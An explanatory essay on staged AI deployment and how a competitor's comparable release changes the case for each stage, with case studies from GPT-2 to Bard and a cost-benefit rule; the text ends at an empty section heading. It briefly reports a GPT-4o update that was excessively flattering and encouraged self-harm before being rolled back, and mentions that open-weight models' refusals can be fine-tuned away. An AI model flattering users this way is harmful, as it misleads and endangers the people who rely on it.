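# How a Rival's Release of Comparable AI Affects Staged Deployment

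## What staged deployment is meant to achieve

Staged deployment means widening access to an AI model in planned steps, and deciding after each step whether to continue, wait or stop. A developer may use a new model internally, then give it to vetted partners, then offer it to the public through its own servers. Some developers finish by publishing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model on their own machines. OpenAI tried staged deployment in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, releasing progressively larger versions. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that this left time to analyse the risks of one size before releasing the next.

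A staged deployment plan covers one company's model, and competitors set their own release schedules. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, ran into this problem during a rollout in June 2026. It had previously restricted its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to organisations such as the US government. Early that month it released a version with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Days later it took Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

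On 16 June, with both models still offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which let anyone download it. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks carried out with software tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was less impressed, finding in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. This suggests that GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute for Mythos 5. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Whether Anthropic still had good reason to expand access slowly depended on what each stage was meant to achieve.

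### The stages, and what a developer can undo at each

In the first stage, only the developer's employees use the model, often for AI research. The developer can end this stage at any time, which also ends the risks that come from use. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR called training much less reversible than use, because once the weights exist, someone may steal them. The developer can delete the weights, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes Anthropic's promise to do so if it could not secure a dangerous model in any other way. But deletion does not remove a stolen copy, or a successor model that employees have already built with the first model's help.

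Outside evaluators may also get access before release, but not for long. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* describes this as apparently the longest documented window among the recent models it covers. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

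The next stage admits vetted partners. OpenAI began this stage for its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, with a small group of trusted organisations. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safeguards that can pause an answer halfway while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI wanted to learn whether these safeguards constrain misuse and whether legitimate users can still do ordinary work. The developer knows its users at this stage and can cut any of them off, but it cannot recall output they have already saved, such as an exploit.

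*Staged release*, a 2024 blog post, gives three examples of limited public access: a weaker version of the model, a cap on the number of users, and a full model without fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or plugins. General access lifts such limits, but the model still runs on the developer's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls the developer keeps: monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. OpenAI used one of these in April 2025, when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators had found an update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, withdrawing the whole model days after launch.

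Even hosted access can't be fully reversed, because competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique known as distillation. xAI's policy, one of the twelve in *Common Elements*, describes large-scale extraction of a model's reasoning as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing power.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A person who uses a hosted model sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back. Because the weights stay on those machines, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, tie each request to an account, and quickly change the model for everyone. A person who downloads open weights has the model as a file and can choose whether to run the developer's filters.

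*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can fine-tune a model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and that thousands of open text models have already been altered for this purpose. It adds that researchers have built models that withstand thousands of steps of such training, but those steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers also cannot reliably withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could make the model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but there is no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing the copies they have.

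OpenAI (2024) told the US telecommunications agency NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the company. OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this because it sells hosted access, but the reasoning holds regardless.

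Publishing weights is therefore the only stage that cannot be reversed, and the usual advice is to offer the model as a hosted service first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends releasing weights only after a hosted period, and only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Some techniques allow a partial release. A developer can keep some layers of the model on its own servers while users run the rest, lock the model to certified hardware, or publish the weights in encrypted form, though current encryption methods work only for models of tens of millions of parameters, which are far too small to be useful here. Casper and colleagues looked for techniques of this kind in the technical reports of 16 prominent open model families, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of them. They did not count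 ordinary beta testing, so some of these developers may have staged their releases in simpler ways.

A hosted period can also end against the developer's will. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Four things a stage can provide

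Releasing a model in stages can help the developer learn about it, give defenders time to prepare, expose fewer people to its faults, and keep open the option to stop. Companies tend to present these benefits together as the case for going slowly, but a competitor's release affects each of them very differently.

A developer can learn about its own model from staged deployment whether or not a rival has released a comparable one. OpenAI told the NTIA that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". In the GPT-5.6 preview, for example, only real customers doing real work can reveal how often the classifiers block an honest security researcher. A competitor's release cannot provide this information, because even a similar model has different safeguards and fails in different places. A developer that skips the stage because a rival has already released therefore knows less about its own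 product. A small stage limits what the developer can learn, however, because a few trusted partners will not behave like a large and partly hostile public.

The goal of giving defenders time depends almost entirely on rivals. People who maintain important software get the model early so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In 2024, OpenAI compared this to responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher keeps a newly found flaw quiet until there has been time to fix it. If a developer gives defenders access today and plans to keep the capability from everyone else for *d* months, but a comparable model reaches attackers from another source after *r* months, the defenders' head start is min(*d*, *r*), the shorter of the two. For example, if the developer planned for six months and a rival's weights appear after two, the defenders get a two-month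 head start. The repairs they made in that time remain in place, but the developer can do nothing to give them the other four months.

Estimates of *r* for cyber capabilities are about half a year. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The institute warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Both lags are counted from the closed model's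 release, so they only roughly indicate how long a model still in an early stage will go without an open equivalent.

Closed competitors can catch up more quickly. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and four months later OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. But at that point OpenAI offered Sol only to approved partners, with safeguards in place. A closed rival that stages its own release shortens the time defenders have to prepare much less than one that publishes weights.

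Staged deployment exposes fewer people to a model's faults, whatever competitors do. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* argues for starting with a few selected deployers on a hosted service, because the provider can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption, and a flaw that testing missed does less damage. If OpenAI had first released the flattering version of GPT-4o to a small share of its users, fewer people would have had their bad ideas encouraged, even with other companies' chatbots on the market.

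The value of being able to stop a deployment depends partly on what rivals have released. Stopping ends the harm from faults specific to one model, whatever else is available. But it keeps a dangerous capability from attackers only while they have no equivalent. Much of the later dispute over marginal risk, the harm a release adds compared with a stated baseline, concerns only this second effect.

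In June 2026, GLM-5.2 could reduce both the defenders' lead and the benefit of Anthropic withholding Mythos 5 from wider release. By CAISI's measurements, it did not eliminate either. Anthropic still had the same reasons to watch how Mythos 5 behaved with a small group of users.

### Whether small steps need stages

Staged deployment helps only if the new model differs enough from the last one for a stage to reveal or delay something important. *Staged release* expresses doubt that this is usually true. In 2024, few releases advanced the frontier by much, and small advances hardly need to be introduced gradually. Staging also looked unnecessary for a company that already had effective tests to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, a safety margin in case those tests fell short, safeguards that resisted attack, and monitoring for misuse. The post also makes the fair criticism that the term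 had become vague since GPT-2.

Despite its scepticism, the same post accepts that staging would matter more if a company were doing everything else very well, which none seemed to be, or once smallish advances could enable catastrophic misuse. A commenter agreed that a barely improved model needs no staging if broader testing would reveal no new vulnerabilities, but made an exception for open weights, where staging means not publishing the weights immediately. That exception seems right, because a mistake in published weights is permanent even if the upgrade that introduced it was small, whereas a developer can patch a hosted model.

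By late 2026 cybersecurity looked much closer to that danger zone. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and building blocks for an attack but did not assemble a complete working one by itself, so it stayed below the top risk threshold in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI still chose a phased release, citing the model's "step change in capabilities" and the limits of its own benchmarks. October brought a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Lambert's account is evidence that the danger has arrived, but not that defences have failed, because he also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

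*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the summer of 2026, raises a different worry. If a company holds a model back while it keeps developing and using better ones internally, the gap between what it has and what the public has seen keeps growing. Several small advances then reach the public as one large one, which society is less prepared for. The post acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that early release helps competitors speed up their own research. It tentatively advises delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down as well. This argument counts more against long stages than against staging itself, and it is weakest where defenders are given the waiting time and actually use it.

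The size of a step also depends on which models the new one is compared with. *Staged release* ends with a modest recommendation, aimed only at misuse, that developers launch frontier models without fine-tuning or other powerful extras and use the narrow release to find problems. A footnote restricts this to models plausibly better at some misuse-related task than any other released model, including competitors' models. Under that rule, a developer's new model could stop needing a careful first stage as soon as a rival released the same capability, even if the developer had learned nothing more about its own model.

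## What counts as a comparable release

A rival's release is comparable if it gives the same kinds of users roughly the same dangerous or valuable capability as the model a developer is holding back. Test scores, which journalists usually rely on to judge this, are not enough, because two models with the same score can differ in what they help people do, who can use them, what safeguards remain in place, and how much money and skill they require.

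### Five dimensions

General test scores are the easiest to find, but they are least useful when a test has become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI cites MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. Models score close together just below that limit even if one is far better at hard work.

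The specific dangerous capability needs its own test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A general score can't replace such a test. GLM-5.2, for example, looked closer to Anthropic's newer models in agentic work than in cyber tests.

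Access matters because attackers can't benefit from a capability they can't reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did not help them while only approved partners could use it. Safeguards also matter, because an attacker can do less with a hosted model that has filters and account bans than with the same model released with open weights.

The remaining barriers are cost and skill. A model with a trillion parameters needs expensive servers and someone who can set them up. This hardly slows a state-backed hacking team, but it may stop a lone novice, at least until a hosting company offers the same open model cheaply through a website.

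Averaging the five into one grade would be a mistake, because high test scores don't make up for attackers being unable to get the rival's model. Whether a release is comparable also depends on whom the developer is worried about, since the same release can be comparable for well-funded hackers but not for novices.

### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news and propaganda. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019 and one with 355 million in May. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) announced the 774-million version on 20 August, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) covered the release of the full model on 5 November.

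Other developers could build such models too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several of these developers also limited what they released. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

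Grover came closest to the danger OpenAI had in mind. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it in the style of GPT-2 but trained it on news articles. They found that readers could rate its propaganda as more plausible than human-written propaganda, so Grover was at least comparable to GPT-2 for producing fake news. But its developers initially withheld the large versions, so most would-be propagandists gained nothing from it. They also found that Grover was the best detector of its own text, which is a reason to give such a model to people working on detection.

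In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a replica of the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he worried less about GPT-2 itself than about the precedent. If somebody always undercuts a developer who waits, he argued, nobody will be able to wait when a model is truly dangerous. His replica also turned out to be a poor match for the original. It had the same number of parameters, but Leahy warned in the notes to his code that he had not matched the original's performance and did not know why.

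OpenGPT-2 was a much better match, comparable to GPT-2 on all five dimensions. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one. They adapted Grover's code and used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and their model scored close to OpenAI's on standard language tests. Anyone could download the weights, and a model of the same size costs about the same to run. GPT-2 had no built-in safeguards that a replica could have left out.

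OpenAI had planned in August to publish the full GPT-2 model "in a few months", and it did so eleven weeks later. In its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It also wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

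OpenAI's most specific reason for releasing the full model came from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. Respondents gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model gained only 0.19 points over the 774-million version, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase in size, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release. This reason rested on a comparison with OpenAI's own previous model, so it would have held even if no replica had existed. After the replica's release on 22 August, withholding the full model did little to hinder a determined propagandist, but it still gave the partners studying extremist misuse and detection eleven weeks to work.

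### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes realistic images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 (Fortune, 2022). It first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added 1,000 people a week from May (OpenAI, 2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list. Its safeguards at that point included filters against violent, adult and political images (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). OpenAI also rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and blocked attempts to depict public figures.

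Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that the company was then testing Stable Diffusion with more than 10,000 people, who made 1.7 million images a day. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described it as similar in function to DALL-E 2 but without the filters against images of public figures. The weights became public on 22 August, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022).

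DALL-E 2 users paid $15 for about 460 images once their free credits ran out. Stable Diffusion was free to download and needed 6.9 gigabytes of video memory, which a good gaming PC had. Its safety classifier was on by default, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users they could readily adjust it. Faking a picture of a politician was therefore easier with Stable Diffusion than with DALL-E 2, which made the release more than comparable for that kind of misuse, even if DALL-E 2 made better pictures.

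OpenAI loosened three restrictions over the next eleven weeks. Around 19 September, according to user posts collected by Gizmodo, it began letting users upload and edit photos of faces, which it had refused in July. On 28 September it dropped the waiting list, as PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E is Now Available to Everyone* (2022) reported the same day. On 3 November it let outside developers build DALL-E into their own products, with OpenAI's filters still in place, as it announced in *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

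Each time, OpenAI gave reasons that concerned its own users and safeguards. In a letter quoted in *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022), the company told users that it had made its filters more robust and built new ways to detect misuse, and that many people wanted to edit family photos or try out hairstyles. It gave much the same reason in its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), saying that learning from real use had improved its safety systems enough for wider access. It mentioned no competitor there or in the November announcement.

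The dates are consistent with Stable Diffusion having caused these changes, but OpenAI was already expanding access quickly. Before the weights appeared in August, it had gone from 200 users to a million invitations and had tied inviting more users to better filters, so open access was the obvious next step. The change on faces is more suspicious, because OpenAI reversed a specific safeguard four weeks after a rival had made it easy to get around. Better filters could explain that too, but a company under competitive pressure would have good reason to give the same explanation.

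### Why outsiders misjudge a rival's model

OpenGPT-2 and Stable Diffusion were easy to judge because anyone could download and test them. A developer has much less evidence about a rival's closed model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that can make a release look more comparable than it is: overestimating what the rival's model can do and underestimating its safeguards. Several safety frameworks let a developer loosen its own safeguards based on such a judgement, so either error could lead it to do so without justification.

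Overestimates come partly from relying on what companies publish. A launch announcement may exaggerate or omit unflattering results, and two companies can run the same benchmark with different tools, numbers of attempts or amounts of computing power. In January 2025, for instance, DeepSeek published R1's scores beside those of OpenAI's o1 with little explanation of how either developer had got them.

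Developers have trouble assessing the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safeguards, before it had established whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues quote its explanation that such evaluations are "inherently challenging" and take longer as models get closer to a threshold. A competitor judging Opus 4 had only a website account, without the weights, training records and unlimited access that Anthropic had.

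Better access does not always settle the question. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of confidential material on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, so a rival reading the assessment sees the conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

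Safeguards are even harder to observe. A tester who gets a refusal from a hosted model can't tell whether the model declined or a separate classifier blocked the request, and someone who gets a harmful answer doesn't know whether the developer has flagged the account for review. Companies also keep some measures secret so that attackers can't plan around them. Williams and colleagues add that different training techniques can produce equally good protection, and that developers appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

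Companies could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing one another's models, as they have occasionally done (OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025), instead of guessing from press releases. When a rival releases its model's weights, a developer can also fine-tune the refusals away and measure the model's remaining capabilities, which removes much of the uncertainty about safeguards. But a developer that wants to release sooner has a motive to believe that its rival has caught up, and a launch announcement is unlikely to correct that belief.

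### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and long agentic tasks, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) compared it with other open models and with closed ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, which runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. These are six of the twelve results, in which higher is better:

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Who ran it |
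|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 71.3 | Amazon |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 69.5 | Outside leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 46.2 | 65.2 | Amazon for Ergo, outside leaderboard for Opus 5.5 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private programming tasks) | 65.4 | 85.3 | Amazon |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 | Amazon |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 | Amazon |

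Ergo looks comparable to Opus 5.5 in the first two rows but trails on the other ten tests, by a factor of almost three on the longest tasks. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. If Amazon's choice of tasks favours either model, it is probably Ergo, so the 20-point gap on AI SWE is hard to dismiss. Part of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 gap may come from the method, because that row compares a score from Amazon's own run with one from an outside leaderboard.

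Ergo's ranking also depends on who evaluates it. In Amazon's programming comparisons, it comes first or second among the open models. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall on another index of agent tasks. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that it scored 38 on the independent Artificial Analysis index, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

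Ergo looks much more like a substitute for Anthropic's previous generation. It beats Opus 4.8 on eleven of Amazon's twelve tests and narrowly trails it on the other. If Anthropic were still holding back a model of that level, Ergo would be a strong but not sufficient reason to ask what the delay was achieving. None of the six tests in the table measures how much a model helps someone break into a network or make a weapon.

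Ergo's open weights give an advantage, in both access and safeguards, to anyone with bad intentions who can run it, but running it is hard. KIberblick puts its size at 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token, the small chunk of text a model handles at a time. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) says it will probably be difficult to run on a company's own premises, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) says Amazon optimised the model for its own chips.

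Ordinary customers can avoid the hardware problem by using Amazon's hosted version, and for them Ergo is the cheaper option. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had Ergo and Opus 5.5 each turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Each took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and produced 20 verified links; Opus cost $1.04 and produced 32. Opus also asked before including a personal topic about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. One transcript is weak evidence, but it illustrates how two models can do the same job and still differ in price, thoroughness and caution.

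### Whether pretraining loss is a better yardstick

With benchmarks this uneven, a single measure of general capability would be useful. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss for a different purpose. He proposed that developers agree on limits to how far they advance their models, based partly on this measure, until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed what the measure misses.

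Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *T* tokens,

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all of them. Lower is better. Perplexity, the other common term, is the exponential of this number. Loss has no ceiling of the MMLU kind that current models have reached, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

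Comparing models from two companies is harder because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first reports a loss per token of 1.2 and the second reports 0.8, which looks much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The companies also test on different data, and according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan cautioned that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights.

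A shared test text, with loss measured per character, would remove most of that problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could set one up fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z, so that it gives every Z a probability of zero and its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

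More seriously for judging a rival's release, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A developer looking only at loss would have called them comparable, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

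Kaplan also plots scores on such an index, the ECI, which Epoch AI developed to place models and benchmarks on one scale. In its basic form, a model of capability *C* should score about σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this makes it possible to estimate *C* even for models that have taken mostly different tests. The index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but a single *C* does not measure a model's ability to work with viruses or exploits in particular. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version relies largely on private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

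Loss may be more useful as a warning about open weights. People who download a model can apply reinforcement learning to it, so a release that looks weak at first may become comparable months later if it includes a strong pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A developer deciding whether a rival has caught up would therefore need to test both the model the rival released and what others can turn its weights into.

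## How a rival's release creates pressure to skip stages

When a rival releases a comparable model, the developer's own model still has the same undiscovered faults. But the developer faces more pressure to skip stages, because customers, investors, employees and governments all have new reasons to object to a delay. The developer may also come to believe that waiting no longer prevents any harm.

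### Where the pressure comes from

Customers are the most direct source of pressure. A model released only to partners earns little, and people who can't buy it can now buy the rival's. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in its first five days in late 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), while Google offered only a limited version of its own chatbot. Users also supply training data. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but the public had been rating its models' answers for two years. Noam Shazeer, who founded the start-up Character.AI, said engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied this kind of feedback.

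Customers lost to a rival may not come back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that an assistant that has learned someone's habits is hard to replace. They also cite research suggesting that the advantage of having more data is weaker when competitors can get the same data, or when more data soon stops helping. A three-month stage therefore hurts a company much more in some markets than in others.

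Investors also worry about losing customers, and they can react before any have left. A private company that needs to raise money during a long deployment stage has to explain why its rival is growing faster. But investors can also punish haste. Fortune (2023) reported that Google lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in a public demonstration.

Employees want people to use what they build. In the year or so before ChatGPT's success, several leading Google researchers left to found language-model start-ups, including Cohere and Adept. Some of those who stayed were frustrated that fear of bad publicity kept new models from becoming products. After ChatGPT came out, Meta employees wrote memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster. A rival's successful launch helps employees argue for faster release, because they can point out that the public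 accepted a flawed product.

Governments that fear falling behind another country may loosen rules that slow releases. Choi and colleagues mention the US AI Action Plan, which aims to "remove red tape and burdensome regulation", and the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the EU's AI Act until 2027. Both make it easier for a company to skip a stage, though neither forces it to. Governments can also encourage caution, as the US did in June 2026 when it asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6.

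Lost sales make a stage more expensive, but the belief that the stage can no longer prevent harm calls its purpose into question. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Kaplan's explanation that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. This can be true of a particular kind of misuse. But the belief is also convenient for a company that already wants to release, and it is much harder to check than a fall in sales.

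### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google moved slowly before ChatGPT's release. In August 2022 it opened a limited version of its conversational model LaMDA to the public through its AI Test Kitchen app. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher bar for quality than others, according to PPC Land. Google also had commercial reasons for caution, because a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertising than a page of links and could make Google liable if the answer is harmful. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, thought the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

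The release of ChatGPT put pressure on Google to move faster. Within a month, Google's management declared a "code red", and CEO Sundar Pichai moved several teams to AI products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Google scored the readiness of new products in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, although child safety still required 100%. The following February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal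 group and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said she overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

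Google kept its staged release of Bard but shortened the stages. On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that trusted testers would get Bard first and the public would follow "in the coming weeks". Public access began in March, but in April Bard was still less widely available than ChatGPT.

Competition probably brought Bard's launch forward by months. According to NDTV, Pichai later said that in a different world Google would have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the product still had many issues when ChatGPT appeared. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had already planned to fully release LaMDA by the end of 2022, so ChatGPT may have changed the schedule less than the code red suggests. The lower fairness score is better evidence of pressure on safety, because Gennai justified it by the need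 for faster releases, not by anything Google had learned about Bard.

Many of Bloomberg's sources were unhappy with how Google treated its ethics staff. Others at the company believed it had done enough checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Still, employees who tested Bard reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. ChatGPT's release did not fix these faults in Bard.

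### When a stage is still worth its cost

A simple rule separates the cost of waiting from its benefit. Suppose a stage prevents expected harm *b* and the delay costs *c*, measured in the same units. A rival's release removes a share *k* of the benefit. The stage is worth keeping if

(1 − *k*)*b* > *c*.

Suppose that before the rival's release, *b* is 10, *c* is 4 and *k* is 0, so the developer keeps the stage. The release then raises *c* to 6, because customers are leaving, and *k* to 0.5, because attackers have another model to use. The remaining benefit is 5, which is less than *c*, so the developer drops the stage.

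Neither change alone would have justified skipping the stage. With only the higher cost, the benefit of 10 still exceeds the cost of 6, and with only the lower benefit, 5 still exceeds 4. Once the cost has risen to 6, the stage is worth keeping if *k* is below 0.4 but not if it is above. A developer that slightly overestimates how comparable the rival's model is could therefore skip a stage it should have kept.

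If the stage is meant to find faults in the developer's own model, *k* is near 0. The benefit is still about 10, so the stage is worth keeping even at the higher cost. Google's testing of Bard was largely for this purpose.

Many stages both keep a capability away from attackers and help find faults. Suppose each provides half of the benefit. If a rival's open weights eliminate the first half, *k* is 0.5 and the stage as planned is no longer worth its cost of 6. But a smaller stage that only looks for faults might cost 3 and still prevent 5 units of harm.

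The rule's result depends on whose costs and benefits it includes. Even if *k* is 0, a company that expects to pay for only half of any harm would weigh a benefit of 5 against a cost of 4 before the rival's release and 6 afterwards. It would then drop a stage that prevents 10 units of harm at a cost of 6. Part of that cost isn't a loss to society, since the customers who leave get a similar product from someone else.

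### Models of the race to be first

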